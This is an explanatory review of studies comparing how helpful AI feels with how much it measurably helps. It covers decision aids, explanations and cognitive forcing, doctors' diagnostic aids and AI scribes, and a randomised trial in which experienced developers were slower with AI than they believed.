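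*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the earlier of the group's two meta-analyses, combined 370 results from 106 experiments in the wider literature up to 2023. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference.

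It mattered more who was better at the task to begin with. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of it. One experiment in the collection used the same set-up for different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
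| Classifying bird photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI. The kind of task mattered too. Human-AI teams scored 0.27 standard deviations below the better of the human or the AI working alone when choosing among fixed options, and 0.19 above it when creating something, though that gain could be due to chance.

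In their 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. The analysis is exploratory, and explanations could produce such gains just by making people defer to an AI that performs better than they do.

### Explanations from language models

The older experiments used simulated AIs or small text classifiers. Language models write fluent arguments for their answers, which could make explanations either more useful or more misleading. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested this with 320 people and GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI. The model predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a set amount. People saw the prediction alone or with an explanation in one of three styles, from neutral to extremely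 persuasive. Accuracy did not differ significantly among the four groups. People followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with none, and much of the added reliance with explanations was on wrong predictions. Bansal and colleagues found something similar with older models.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found opposite results for two kinds of problem. In the first experiment, 27 people solved visual pattern puzzles in three stages. They answered alone, saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation, which was either text written by a language model or a map of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the AI's answer and stayed level, at 48.8%, after the explanation. Confidence stayed level with the AI's answer (3.66 and then 3.61 out of 5) and rose to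 3.81 after the explanation.

On LSAT questions, by contrast, explanations from ChatGPT-5 helped a great deal. The AI was right on 60% of the questions.

| Aid | Accuracy when AI right | Accuracy when AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

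People with the AI's explanations did better both when its advice was right and when it was wrong, and they were the only group to outperform the AI working alone. They also gave their aid the highest ratings for clarity, understanding and trust, so felt helpfulness matched measured performance in this study. The study had only 20 people in each group, so the result needs repeating. Even the people with explanations left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

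The difference between the tasks may lie in how easily people can check an explanation. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper about defending users from manipulative chatbots, cites five experiments, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking took less effort than solving the problem. People can follow a written argument about a logic question line by line, but to check a written account of a visual pattern they have to look at the puzzle again. Sources offer another way to check. *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of chatbots that ask clarifying questions, cites work in which explanations increased reliance on a language model while sources helped people reject its wrong answers.

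### More confidence, no time saved

A worker's confidence is especially hard to check when the work has no answer key. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 crowdworkers label quotes from community conversations by theme. In the main experiment, the quotes came from discussions of COVID-19 vaccination in New York. Some workers had no help, and others saw labels suggested by GPT-4.

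Unaided workers averaged 54 seconds per quote, and workers with GPT-4's suggestions took between 66 and 79. Aided workers also had to rate the suggestions, which may explain the extra time, so the experiment is better evidence that the suggestions saved no time than that they slowed people down. Aided workers felt more confident in their answers and thought they understood the task better, but they did not do significantly better or worse on questions that checked their basic understanding.

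The suggestions changed which labels workers chose. Without seeing the suggestions, a majority of workers chose only 40% of the labels that GPT-4 suggested. With them, the figure was between 81% and 87%. Workers who accept a suggestion about an ambiguous quote aren't necessarily wrong, but their labels are a problem for anyone using them to grade the model. GPT-4's average F1 score, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.47 against the unaided workers' labels and 0.79 against the aided workers' labels.

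### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing interrupts a quick judgment so that a person has to reason about it. Doctors do this with checklists and pauses before a diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to AI advice in an experiment with 199 crowdworkers. Participants looked at a photographed meal, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. They had about ten options for each choice. A simulated AI gave advice that was right on three quarters of the questions.

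One set of participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. The cognitive forcing designs delayed or withheld them in three ways:

- **On demand:** the suggestion appeared only if the participant clicked a button.
- **Update:** participants answered alone, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- **Wait:** participants watched a "processing" message for 30 seconds before the suggestion appeared.

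The table shows how well people identified the ingredient to remove. Each participant tried two designs, and the figures are averages adjusted for this.

| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong answer | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to think first cut over-reliance by a quarter, but when the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people without any AI. Forcing didn't significantly improve overall accuracy. People did 19 points better when the AI was wrong but only one point better overall, which implies that they did about five points worse when it was right.

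People found the forcing designs more complex. They also trusted them slightly less (3.72 against 3.91 out of 5) and were slightly less keen to use them often (3.62 against 3.78), but neither difference was significant. The paper's summary includes a stronger claim, that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. This claim is based on the finding that people who reported less trust and liking did better when the AI was wrong. That correlation could reflect differences between people as well as between designs, because a sceptical person may both reject more advice and give lower ratings. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another in accuracy or ratings.

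The benefits depended partly on need for cognition, or how much people enjoy mental effort. Buçinca and colleagues split participants at the median on this trait. When the AI was wrong, forcing helped both groups find the right ingredient to remove, with accuracy rising from 8% to 29% in the high group and from 9% to 26% in the low group. But only the high group became significantly better at getting the full answer, including the replacement, with a rise from 2% to 11%. Although the high group gained most, it trusted and liked the forcing designs less than immediate suggestions, while the low group rated the two about the same.

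Later tests of cognitive forcing have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment on psychiatric risk decisions, with 373 participants, in which three forcing designs did not reduce the AI's influence. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing prompts on 214 people who reviewed plans and drafts written by GPT-4o, some with planted errors. One prompt asked people to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another asked what would happen if the most important step failed or changed. People missed fewer errors with the assumptions prompt but found the "what if" prompt more helpful. This resembles the 2021 trade-off, but the evidence is weak. Neither prompt significantly changed over-reliance compared with no prompt, and the assumptions prompt was associated with less accurate feedback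 in a statistical model that adjusted for differences between people.

### An aid that people may abandon

An employer who chooses a decision aid by its ratings may get one that lets errors through. Choosing by accuracy in an experiment is also risky, because people may avoid an aid that makes them wait or work harder. Suppose one aid raises accuracy by 10 points but staff use it in only 40% of cases, while a more pleasant aid raises it by 6 points and is used in 90%. The average gains across all cases are 4 points and 5.4 points, so the pleasant aid helps more. Buçinca and colleagues warn that users may resist forcing designs, but their participants spent about 15 minutes on the task, so the study could not show whether people would abandon such an aid over weeks of work.

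Forcing can also become less useful as the AI improves. In the 2021 experiment, it raised accuracy by 19 points on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong and lowered it by an implied five points on the rest, for a slight overall gain. If those effects held with an AI that was right 95% of the time, forcing would lower overall accuracy by about four points. It could still be worthwhile where following bad advice does much more harm than ignoring good advice.

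One way round the dilemma is to interrupt people only when they are likely to know better than the AI. Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Who Should I Trust*, using a task in which people guessed whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They built a simple model of each person's decision rules, let the person correct it, and used it to estimate how often that person would be right on similar cases. They then compared this estimate with the AI's confidence. Their three designs either showed people the comparison or adapted the advice to it, encouraging people to think independently when they were more likely to be right and to rely on the AI when it was. In an experiment with 293 people, the designs improved both team performance and people's judgment of when to trust the AI, compared with aids based on the AI's confidence alone. Most ratings of the experience did not differ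 significantly, so people did not clearly like the designs any less.

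## Doctors using AI for diagnosis and for paperwork

Doctors use AI to help diagnose patients and to help with the paperwork each patient requires. Researchers can score a diagnosis as right or wrong, as they did with the decision aids above. For paperwork, they measure time spent from computer logs and ask doctors how hard the work felt. In both uses, doctors' reports differ from the measured results. When AI advice leads doctors into error, their confidence does not drop. Doctors who use AI for paperwork report far more relief than the few minutes saved would suggest, though some of that relief is probably real.

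### GPT-4 and fifty doctors

The best-known trial of a language model in diagnosis is *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). In late 2023, it gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. The cases described real patients but had never been published, so they could not have been in GPT-4's training data. All the doctors could use their usual reference works and search engines, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4.

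For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, their final choice, and up to three next steps, such as tests. Graders who did not know which doctors had used GPT-4 awarded points for every part, so the score reflects the doctors' reasoning as well as their final answer.

| | Median score per case |
|---|---|
| Doctors without GPT-4 | 74% |
| Doctors with GPT-4 | 76% |
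| GPT-4 alone | 92% |

The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two groups of doctors ran from −4 to 8 points. This excludes a large benefit but not a modest one, as *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out. Doctors with GPT-4 also took slightly less time per case (a median of 519 seconds against 565), but this difference could easily be due to chance.

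GPT-4 alone outscored the doctors without it by 16 points, with a wide interval of 2 to 30. It had some advantages, since the researchers had refined its prompt beforehand and the doctors got no training in prompting. Clinicians had also already questioned and examined each patient and summarized the findings, which a doctor would normally have to do first. Even so, doctors who could use GPT-4 gained almost nothing from it, although it scored 92% alone. The trial did not test why. Goh and colleagues suggest that the doctors prompted it badly, while others suspect that they clung to their first idea and dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it.

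Newer models have since overtaken GPT-4, so the trial provides little evidence of how well AI can diagnose today. It also provides no evidence about felt helpfulness, because Goh and colleagues report no ratings from the doctors of GPT-4's help or of their own confidence.

### Wrong advice about eardrums

A Swedish experiment recorded both confidence and accuracy on the same cases. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) showed photographs of 21 eardrums to 259 people, mostly primary care doctors and trainees, with some medical students. For each photograph, participants had 30 seconds to decide whether the eardrum was normal, had fluid behind it, or was acutely infected. The distinction matters because doctors often prescribe antibiotics for acute infection. Participants also rated their confidence from 1 to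 6.

They then saw the same photographs in a new order, each with probabilities that supposedly came from an AI but that one of the researchers had made up. These probabilities pointed to the right diagnosis for 18 photographs and to a wrong one for the other three.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all 21 photographs | 64% | 75% |
| Accuracy, 18 with right advice | 67% | 83% |
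| Accuracy, 3 with wrong advice | 41% | 25% |
| Confidence, 18 with right advice | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| Confidence, 3 with wrong advice | 3.2 | 3.2 |

The formula for overall accuracy from the previous section gives:

(18 × 83% + 3 × 25%) ÷ 21 ≈ 75%

Accuracy rose by 16 points when the advice was right and fell by 16 points when it was wrong. Right advice was six times as common as wrong advice, so the harm from wrong advice again doesn't show in the overall figure.

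Participants' confidence did not reflect the harm from the wrong advice either. They were rightly less sure about the three photographs from the start, since these were harder, but their confidence did not change when their accuracy fell from 41% to 25%.

On 322 occasions, someone who had been right alone then saw wrong advice, and on 174 of them (54%) the person switched to a wrong answer. Some of those switches would have happened anyway, because people are inconsistent when they see a picture twice. Even when the advice agreed with a correct first answer, participants changed to a wrong one 9% of the time. The wrong advice appears to explain much of the difference, although inconsistency is probably higher on hard photographs. All participants had already answered alone, as in some cognitive forcing designs, but this did not prevent the switches.

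When the AI gave wrong advice, the accuracy of doctors with at least 11 years' experience fell from 56% to 36%, a larger drop than the average, which suggests that the advice misled them. They still scored higher than their juniors. The size of the effect is uncertain because the result comes from 34 such doctors and three photographs. Hedman and colleagues write that the most experienced doctors "were not misled by incorrect AI suggestions", but they rely on an index of how far the AI drew people into error, which was just below the danger threshold for this group.

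### Opinions of the advice

Doctors can also think poorly of advice and still follow it. In *Do as AI Say* (2021), Gaube and colleagues gave doctors chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it wrong. Human experts wrote all of the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when it had the AI label, but wrong advice made doctors less accurate whichever label it had.

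*AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a systematic review by Ba Srada, Bawazir and colleagues (2026), includes an experiment on diagnosing sore throats. In simulated remote consultations, 121 clinicians estimated whether patients had strep throat, using either an AI that explained its predictions or the Centor score, a familiar checklist of symptoms. The clinicians made better predictions with the AI, but their average trust was 4.95 for the checklist and about 4.6 for two of the AI's explanation styles. With those two styles, they also asked for more confirmatory tests on patients whose result should have been negative. The average rates were 0.45 and 0.51, compared with 0.30 for the checklist.

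The experimenters had made sure the AI was always right, so the extra tests were unnecessary. The clinicians could not have known that, and double-checking an unfamiliar tool is sensible. But the experiment shows how people can miss some of the benefit of an accurate aid because they do not believe it. The checklist would have come out ahead on ratings, and the AI would have come out ahead on predictions.

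Doctors decide how far to trust an AI partly by comparing it with what they already think. Kuang, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage*, interviewed 20 doctors at a Singapore clinic where software sorted chest X-rays into normal and abnormal before a radiologist read them. Doctors gained confidence in the software when it matched the radiologist's report or their own reading. The radiologist's report is a much better check than the doctor's own reading, because doctors who judge the software by their own reading will think it is accurate when it repeats their mistakes and wrong when it corrects them.

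### From written cases to patients

Most of the evidence comes from written or simulated cases. Doctors who score well on these may be less accurate with real patients, and even an accurate diagnosis may not improve a patient's health. Ba Srada and colleagues searched for studies of AI that supports clinicians in remote consultations and found only six, including Goh's trial. They rated the certainty of the main findings as low or very low. One person did all the screening, so they may have missed some studies.

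The largest of the six covers 102,059 real online visits. An AI proposed a list of possible diagnoses, and the clinician's final diagnosis was on the list 84.2% of the time. This figure measures agreement rather than accuracy. The clinicians had seen the list before they decided, so the AI may have influenced the diagnoses that researchers used to check it.

In a study of 461 real urgent-care visits, reviewers rated the AI's first recommendations as optimal in 77.1% of cases and the doctors' final recommendations as optimal in 67.1%. The reviewers could tell which recommendations were the AI's, and the researchers left out cases in which the AI had low confidence. The result suggests that the AI gave good advice, but not that it helped anyone, because it is unclear whether the doctors had looked at its recommendations. In a simulation, specialists preferred an AI called AMIE to 20 primary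 care doctors on 30 of 32 measures, but AMIE worked alone, so this result doesn't show that it helped anyone either.

Software can also perform worse in outside tests than its developer reported. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) describes an outside test of Epic's widely used program for warning hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had reported a score of 0.76 to 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The outside researchers measured 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays. At the alert threshold they tested, the program missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis.

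The main outcomes in the review by Ba Srada and colleagues were diagnosis, referrals and tests, and clinicians' confidence, rather than patients' health. The reviewers call for trials in ordinary practice that check each diagnosis against an independent standard. Such trials would measure accuracy with real patients, but researchers would still have to follow those patients to learn whether they fared better.

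### Drafted replies to patients

Patients increasingly write to their doctors through hospital websites, and answering them takes up much of the day. In the summer of 2023, Stanford began using GPT-4 to draft replies, which clinicians could edit or ignore in favor of a blank page. In *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024) studied 162 doctors, nurses and pharmacists, comparing their first five weeks with the drafts to the five weeks before.

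The clinicians used 20% of the drafts on average. Handling a reply took about 260 seconds before the pilot and 268 seconds during it, not a significant change. But reported task load fell from 61 to 47 on a 100-point scale adapted from the NASA-TLX, and work exhaustion fell from 1.95 to 1.62 on a scale from 0 to 4. Before the pilot, clinicians tended to agree that drafts would save them time, and afterwards they agreed almost as much.

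The average clinician used fewer than nine drafts in five weeks, which seems too few to take almost a quarter off anyone's workload. Even an unused draft may help a person get started, though. There was also no comparison group, so something else may have made the second period easier. Only 73 of the 162 clinicians answered both surveys, and those who liked the tool may have been more willing to answer.

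A study at the University of California San Diego had a better design. In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 25 volunteer doctors to get the drafts at once and 27 others to get them three weeks later, with 70 colleagues as a further comparison. With drafts, doctors spent 21.8% longer reading before they replied, presumably because they had a draft to read as well as a message. In the first group this was about five seconds per message. Writing time did not change significantly, and replies became 17.9% longer.

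Some of the doctors valued the drafts' warmth. One wrote that the empathic tone "makes me feel better sending it", though others found it "overly nice". Patients may value longer and kinder replies more, in which case the doctors wrote better replies in the same amount of time. But the researchers measured the length of the replies, not what patients thought of them.

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used. Time savings were inconsistent, though many clinicians felt less burdened.

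### Scribes that write the visit note

An AI scribe records the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts a note for the medical record, which the doctor corrects and signs. The evidence on scribes is stronger than that on drafted replies because it includes two randomised trials from 2025.

In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, Nabla or no scribe for two months. The table shows the changes relative to doctors without a scribe.

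| | DAX | Nabla |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent writing notes | −1.7% (not significant) | −9.5% |
| Task load, scale of 0 to 400 | −39.9 | −31.7 (just short of significant) |
| Work exhaustion, scale of 0 to 4 | −0.32 | −0.23 (just short of significant) |

DAX saved no measurable time, yet its users reported at least as much relief as users of Nabla, which did save time. Doctors used their scribe in only about a third of visits, and according to Lobentanzer, about 15% of doctors assigned one never used it. The averages therefore understate a scribe's effect in the visits where doctors use it. Still, the average time saved is far below the five minutes per visit that Microsoft has advertised for DAX.

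Afshar and colleagues ran the other trial, in which 66 primary care clinicians received the scribe Abridge at staggered dates over 24 weeks. A combined score for exhaustion and disengagement fell by 0.44 points, according to *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026). Consultant360, a medical news site, reports that time spent on notes also fell, but professional fulfilment did not rise significantly.

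Gong and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of workload and burnout among health workers who use AI. They pooled three of these studies and estimate that AI lowers work exhaustion by 0.35 points on a scale from 0 to 4. They present this as a result for scribes, although one of the three is Garcia's study of drafted replies. They calculate that the effect in a new setting would probably fall between −1.03 and +0.33, so the next hospital to try a scribe could see a large improvement or none. They have moderate certainty that scribes reduce mental workload and low certainty that scribes reduce burnout, since most participants had volunteered to try the tool early.

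Studies without a comparison group tend to report more dramatic results. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe, but without a comparison group, we can't tell how much of the drop the scribe caused. A study of 3,442 doctors, described in *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes*, shows how misleading before-and-after figures can be. Scribe users cut their time on notes from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes per visit, a saving of 30 seconds. But doctors in the same organisation who did not use the scribe went from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes, so only about 12 of the 30 seconds can be attributed to the scribe.

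The largest controlled comparison of AI scribes, published in April 2026, followed about 8,600 clinicians at five American institutions, a fifth of whom adopted one. Adopters spent about two minutes less in the medical record per hour of patient care, according to NEJM Clinician. *How much are AI scribes actually cutting down EHR time?*, in Becker's Physician Leadership, reports that their time in the record outside working hours did not fall significantly. Rebecca Mishuris, one of the researchers, told Mass General Brigham's news service in *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time* that savings of this size were "unlikely to fully account for changes in burnout".

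### The case that doctors misjudge the minutes

If the time saved is too small to explain doctors' relief, they may think they are saving much more time than they are. The most direct test is *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (Adler-Milstein, DeMasi and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of California, San Francisco. The researchers asked 252 doctors how an AI scribe had affected their documentation time and compared the answers with each doctor's logs. Of the doctors, 86.5% said the scribe had reduced their documentation time. Average logged time fell from 22.2 to 17.3 minutes per scheduled hour, so as a group they were right that it had decreased.

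Individual doctors' answers were only weakly related to their own logs. A doctor whose logged time had not changed had a 31% chance of saying that the scribe cut it "significantly". For a doctor who had saved 20 minutes per scheduled hour, a very large saving, the chance was 43%. The relation was not statistically significant, though the researchers had left out the ten doctors who thought the scribe added to their work time, which may have hidden part of it. Even so, a hospital could not use these answers to find out which doctors had saved time. The logs suggest that it was mainly those who had been slow at their notes before.

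In a pilot in Hawaii, clinicians reported a larger drop in after-hours work than the logs showed. Harvey, Morita and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, followed 79 clinicians for three months. The share who said they worked in the medical record for eight or more hours a week outside clinic hours fell from 32% before the pilot to 8% afterwards. In the logs of the 45 heaviest users, after-hours work fell from 27 to 24 minutes a day, which could be chance, and total time on notes fell by 13.6 minutes a day.

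The starting figures do not match either. Twenty-seven minutes a day is a little over two hours in a five-day week, so it would be surprising if a third of the clinicians really worked eight hours. The two sets of figures cover different groups, and the logs define after-hours work more narrowly than a doctor might. But the doctors probably overestimated their evening work before they had the scribe, and then overestimated how much it had fallen.

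Not every doctor makes this mistake. One doctor in *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden* called the scribe "far less time-saving than I had anticipated".

### The case that the relief is real

The other possibility is that the scribe makes the work easier without making it much shorter. Without a scribe, a doctor has to listen, examine, remember what the patient said and often type, all at once. The scribe relieves the doctor of having to remember. Correcting a draft for an hour may also be less tiring than spending an hour in the evening reconstructing six conversations. Adler-Milstein and colleagues suggest that this lighter mental load could feel like saved time.

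The best evidence for this is the DAX group in the trial by Lukac and colleagues, which reported a lower task load than doctors without a scribe. Because the doctors were randomly assigned, neither enthusiasm for AI nor an easier season can explain the difference. Saved time cannot explain it either, because the DAX group saved hardly any. The doctors in Hawaii reported a similar change: their ratings of how mentally demanding it was to write notes fell from 12.3 to 6.6 on a 20-point scale. These ratings measure mental demand, so they can be accurate whatever the logs show about time.

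A serious weakness of these trials, however, is that doctors knew whether they had a scribe. Those who received one may report feeling better because they expect it to help, and those who hoped for one but didn't get it may report feeling worse. The similar ratings for DAX and Nabla are as consistent with this explanation as with real relief. The ratings were also secondary outcomes in the trial by Lukac and colleagues, who say that larger trials need to confirm them.

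Expectation probably does not fully explain the relief clinicians report, because they do not report it with every AI tool. Gong and colleagues describe a sepsis alert in a children's emergency department that raised reported workload from 43 to 57. They also describe software that marks suspicious areas on prostate scans. Radiologists took 23.1 minutes per scan with it, compared with 15.7 without it, but their workload ratings did not change significantly. So a tool can slow clinicians down without raising their workload ratings, and it can also reduce their effort without saving time.

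The two explanations are compatible, and the evidence partly supports both. The logs are a more reliable measure of minutes saved than doctors' estimates, many of which are wrong. Doctors' own reports are the best measure of how draining the work is, and the randomised trials make it likely that scribes help, though how much is still uncertain. The evidence on burnout is weaker. In Hawaii, the share of clinicians reporting it fell from 59.5% to 50.6%, which could be due to chance. Trials that also tracked sick leave and resignations would show whether the relief lasts and changes what doctors do.

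If hospital managers add appointments to fill the time doctors say they save, they will be filling time that mostly does not exist. Adler-Milstein and colleagues warn that seeing more patients could cancel any gain in well-being. Developers could also go wrong by treating relief and saved time as the same benefit. Users of DAX and Nabla reported about the same relief, so using workload ratings as a reward signal would not have trained DAX to save time. Rewarding minutes saved would have missed most of what DAX's users valued.

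Felt helpfulness and measured team performance both leave out the patient's experience. In Hawaii, clinicians' average rating of their ability to give patients undivided attention rose from 3.5 to 4.1 out of 5. Among patients of the heaviest users, the share who said the clinician had definitely listened carefully rose only from 92.6% to 93.2%. That share had little room to rise, so the clinicians may still have been right that they were more attentive.

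Errors in the notes matter more. Doctors in the Los Angeles trial reported that both scribes "occasionally" made clinically significant mistakes, and the researchers recorded one mild adverse event. In Hawaii, clinicians rated 86.6% of a sample of notes as accurate, but they were rating drafts they had corrected or approved themselves. A doctor who misses an error in a draft will also miss it when rating it, and the error stays in the record for the next doctor to rely on.

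## Experienced programmers who felt faster and were slower

Programmers, like doctors, can misjudge how much time AI saves them. In early 2025, the research organisation METR timed experienced programmers working with and without AI, and asked them before and afterwards to estimate how much time it saved. They believed AI had made them faster, but it had made them slower. AI tools have improved a great deal since then. When METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay.

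### Sixteen developers and a coin flip

For the first trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers of large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to improve. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had over a million lines of code. Each developer listed tasks the project needed, such as fixing bugs or adding features, in pieces of up to about two hours, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then flipped a simulated coin for each task to decide whether the developer could use AI.

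When the coin flip came up in favor of AI, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They earned $150 an hour, usually recorded their screens, and noted how long each task took, including any changes a reviewer asked for. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without.

Earlier field studies had counted lines of code or completed tasks. AI can raise both without raising productivity, by making code wordier or by leading people to split one task into several. In this study, the developers described every task before the coin flip, so neither effect could make AI look faster.

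The table converts the results into minutes for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| | Change in time with AI | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | −39% | 61 |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | −38% | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 76 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 80 |
| Measured | +19% | 119 |

The 95% confidence interval for the measured slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so a task that took 100 minutes without AI would take between 102 and 139 minutes with it. After the study, the developers believed that AI saved them 20 minutes on such a task, when it actually added 19. Their estimate had changed by only four minutes after weeks of experience.

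### How the 19% was calculated

No developer did the same task twice, so the researchers had to compare different tasks. They fitted this equation to all 246:

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + ε

T is the time the task took, and AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise. F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, used as a measure of the task's difficulty. The last term, ε, covers everything else that made a task quicker or slower. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so an AI that makes every task 19% longer adds the same amount to log T for a ten-minute task as for a three-hour one. That amount is β, and the percentage change is e^β − 1, so a 19% slowdown corresponds to a β of about 0.174.

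The equation uses the forecasts to correct for difficulty, because chance had put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. Developers expected those tasks to take 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the others. Comparing average times without this correction gives a slowdown of 34%. The forecasts were good enough for this purpose, since their correlation with the actual times was about 0.6. The developers knew fairly well which tasks would be long, but were wrong about how AI would affect the time they took.

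The measured slowdown relies on times the developers reported themselves, so Becker and colleagues checked those times against the length of the screen recordings. For the tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 25% by the recordings and 24% by the developers' own figures. The developers could therefore say accurately how long a task had taken, but they misjudged how long it would have taken without AI. Each had done tasks with and without AI, but the tasks differed so much in difficulty that a casual comparison of the times would have shown little.

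### Where the time went

The researchers labelled 143 hours of screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds and analysed the 84 hours that passed their quality checks. When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. They were also idle somewhat more. They spent about 9% of their time (about 11 minutes of a 119-minute task) checking and cleaning up the AI's work, and 4% (about 5 minutes) waiting for it. Neither is enough to explain the slowdown by itself.

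Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the changes that Cursor's AI proposed. Three quarters said they read every line of AI code, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to it. One developer "wasted at least an hour" trying to solve a problem with AI before undoing all the changes and writing the code by hand. Another said it was hard to tell the model about an odd case that one line of code handled. The developers knew about the case, but nobody had written it down.

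Becker and colleagues considered 20 possible explanations for the slowdown. They found some support for five:

- Developers were too optimistic about AI and used it when they should not have.
- They knew their projects so well that there was little left for AI to speed up.
- The projects were large and complicated, which made the AI perform worse.
- The AI's output was often unusable.
- The AI lacked the unwritten knowledge that the developers relied on.

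The researchers have some evidence for the second from the trial itself, where developers lost more time on the kinds of task they rated themselves expert in. AI could help a lot with unfamiliar work. One developer who had never used a certain feature of Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, thought the task would have taken three hours longer without AI.

Optimism differs from the other four because it is a misjudgment of the AI's help that itself slowed developers down. They kept using the AI because they thought it was working, although they could turn it off at any time. Anyone who judged it correctly should have lost hardly any time to it.

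Six possible explanations for the slowdown found little support. Weak models are an unlikely cause, because the developers mostly used the best ones of the time. Using an unfamiliar editor doesn't explain the result, because developers who used similar editors with and without AI were still slowed by 24%. Cheating was rare, with AI appearing in three of 54 recordings of tasks where it was forbidden. Unfinished tasks and the choice of time measure or equation made little difference.

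The other nine remain open, including the possibility that developers traded speed for ease. Some said working with AI took less effort, though others noticed no difference, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study. Doctors similarly reported relief from scribes that saved no time.

Developers may also have been slower with AI because they did more work on each task. They wrote 47% more code relative to the task's expected length when they had AI, though that difference could be chance. But the developers who said AI had led them to expand their tasks were slowed less than the others, when this explanation would have them slowed more. Lobentanzer attributes the slowdown to checking and fixing AI code, which took more time than the AI saved. The recordings fit that account, but Becker and colleagues call their evidence on causes speculative because the trial was too small to test 20 explanations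 separately.

### Objections to the slowdown

Sixteen people is a small sample. The coin flips make the comparison fair for these developers, three quarters of whom were slower with AI, but the interval of 2% to 39% comes close to zero and is a poor guide to how other programmers would have done. The result is much better evidence that AI did not save these developers the 20% they believed it had than of the exact size of the slowdown, because even a 2% slowdown is 22 points away from their estimate.

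Critics also blame inexperience with the tools. Nearly all the developers had used chatbots, but only 44% had used Cursor. Becker and colleagues reply that those who had used it were slowed about as much as those who had not, and that leaving out each developer's first eight tasks with AI did not change the result. They also saw no improvement over the first 50 hours of use. The one developer with more than 50 hours was faster with AI. That might mean the skill takes a long time to learn, or that this person had grown slower without AI, but one developer is too small a sample to tell.

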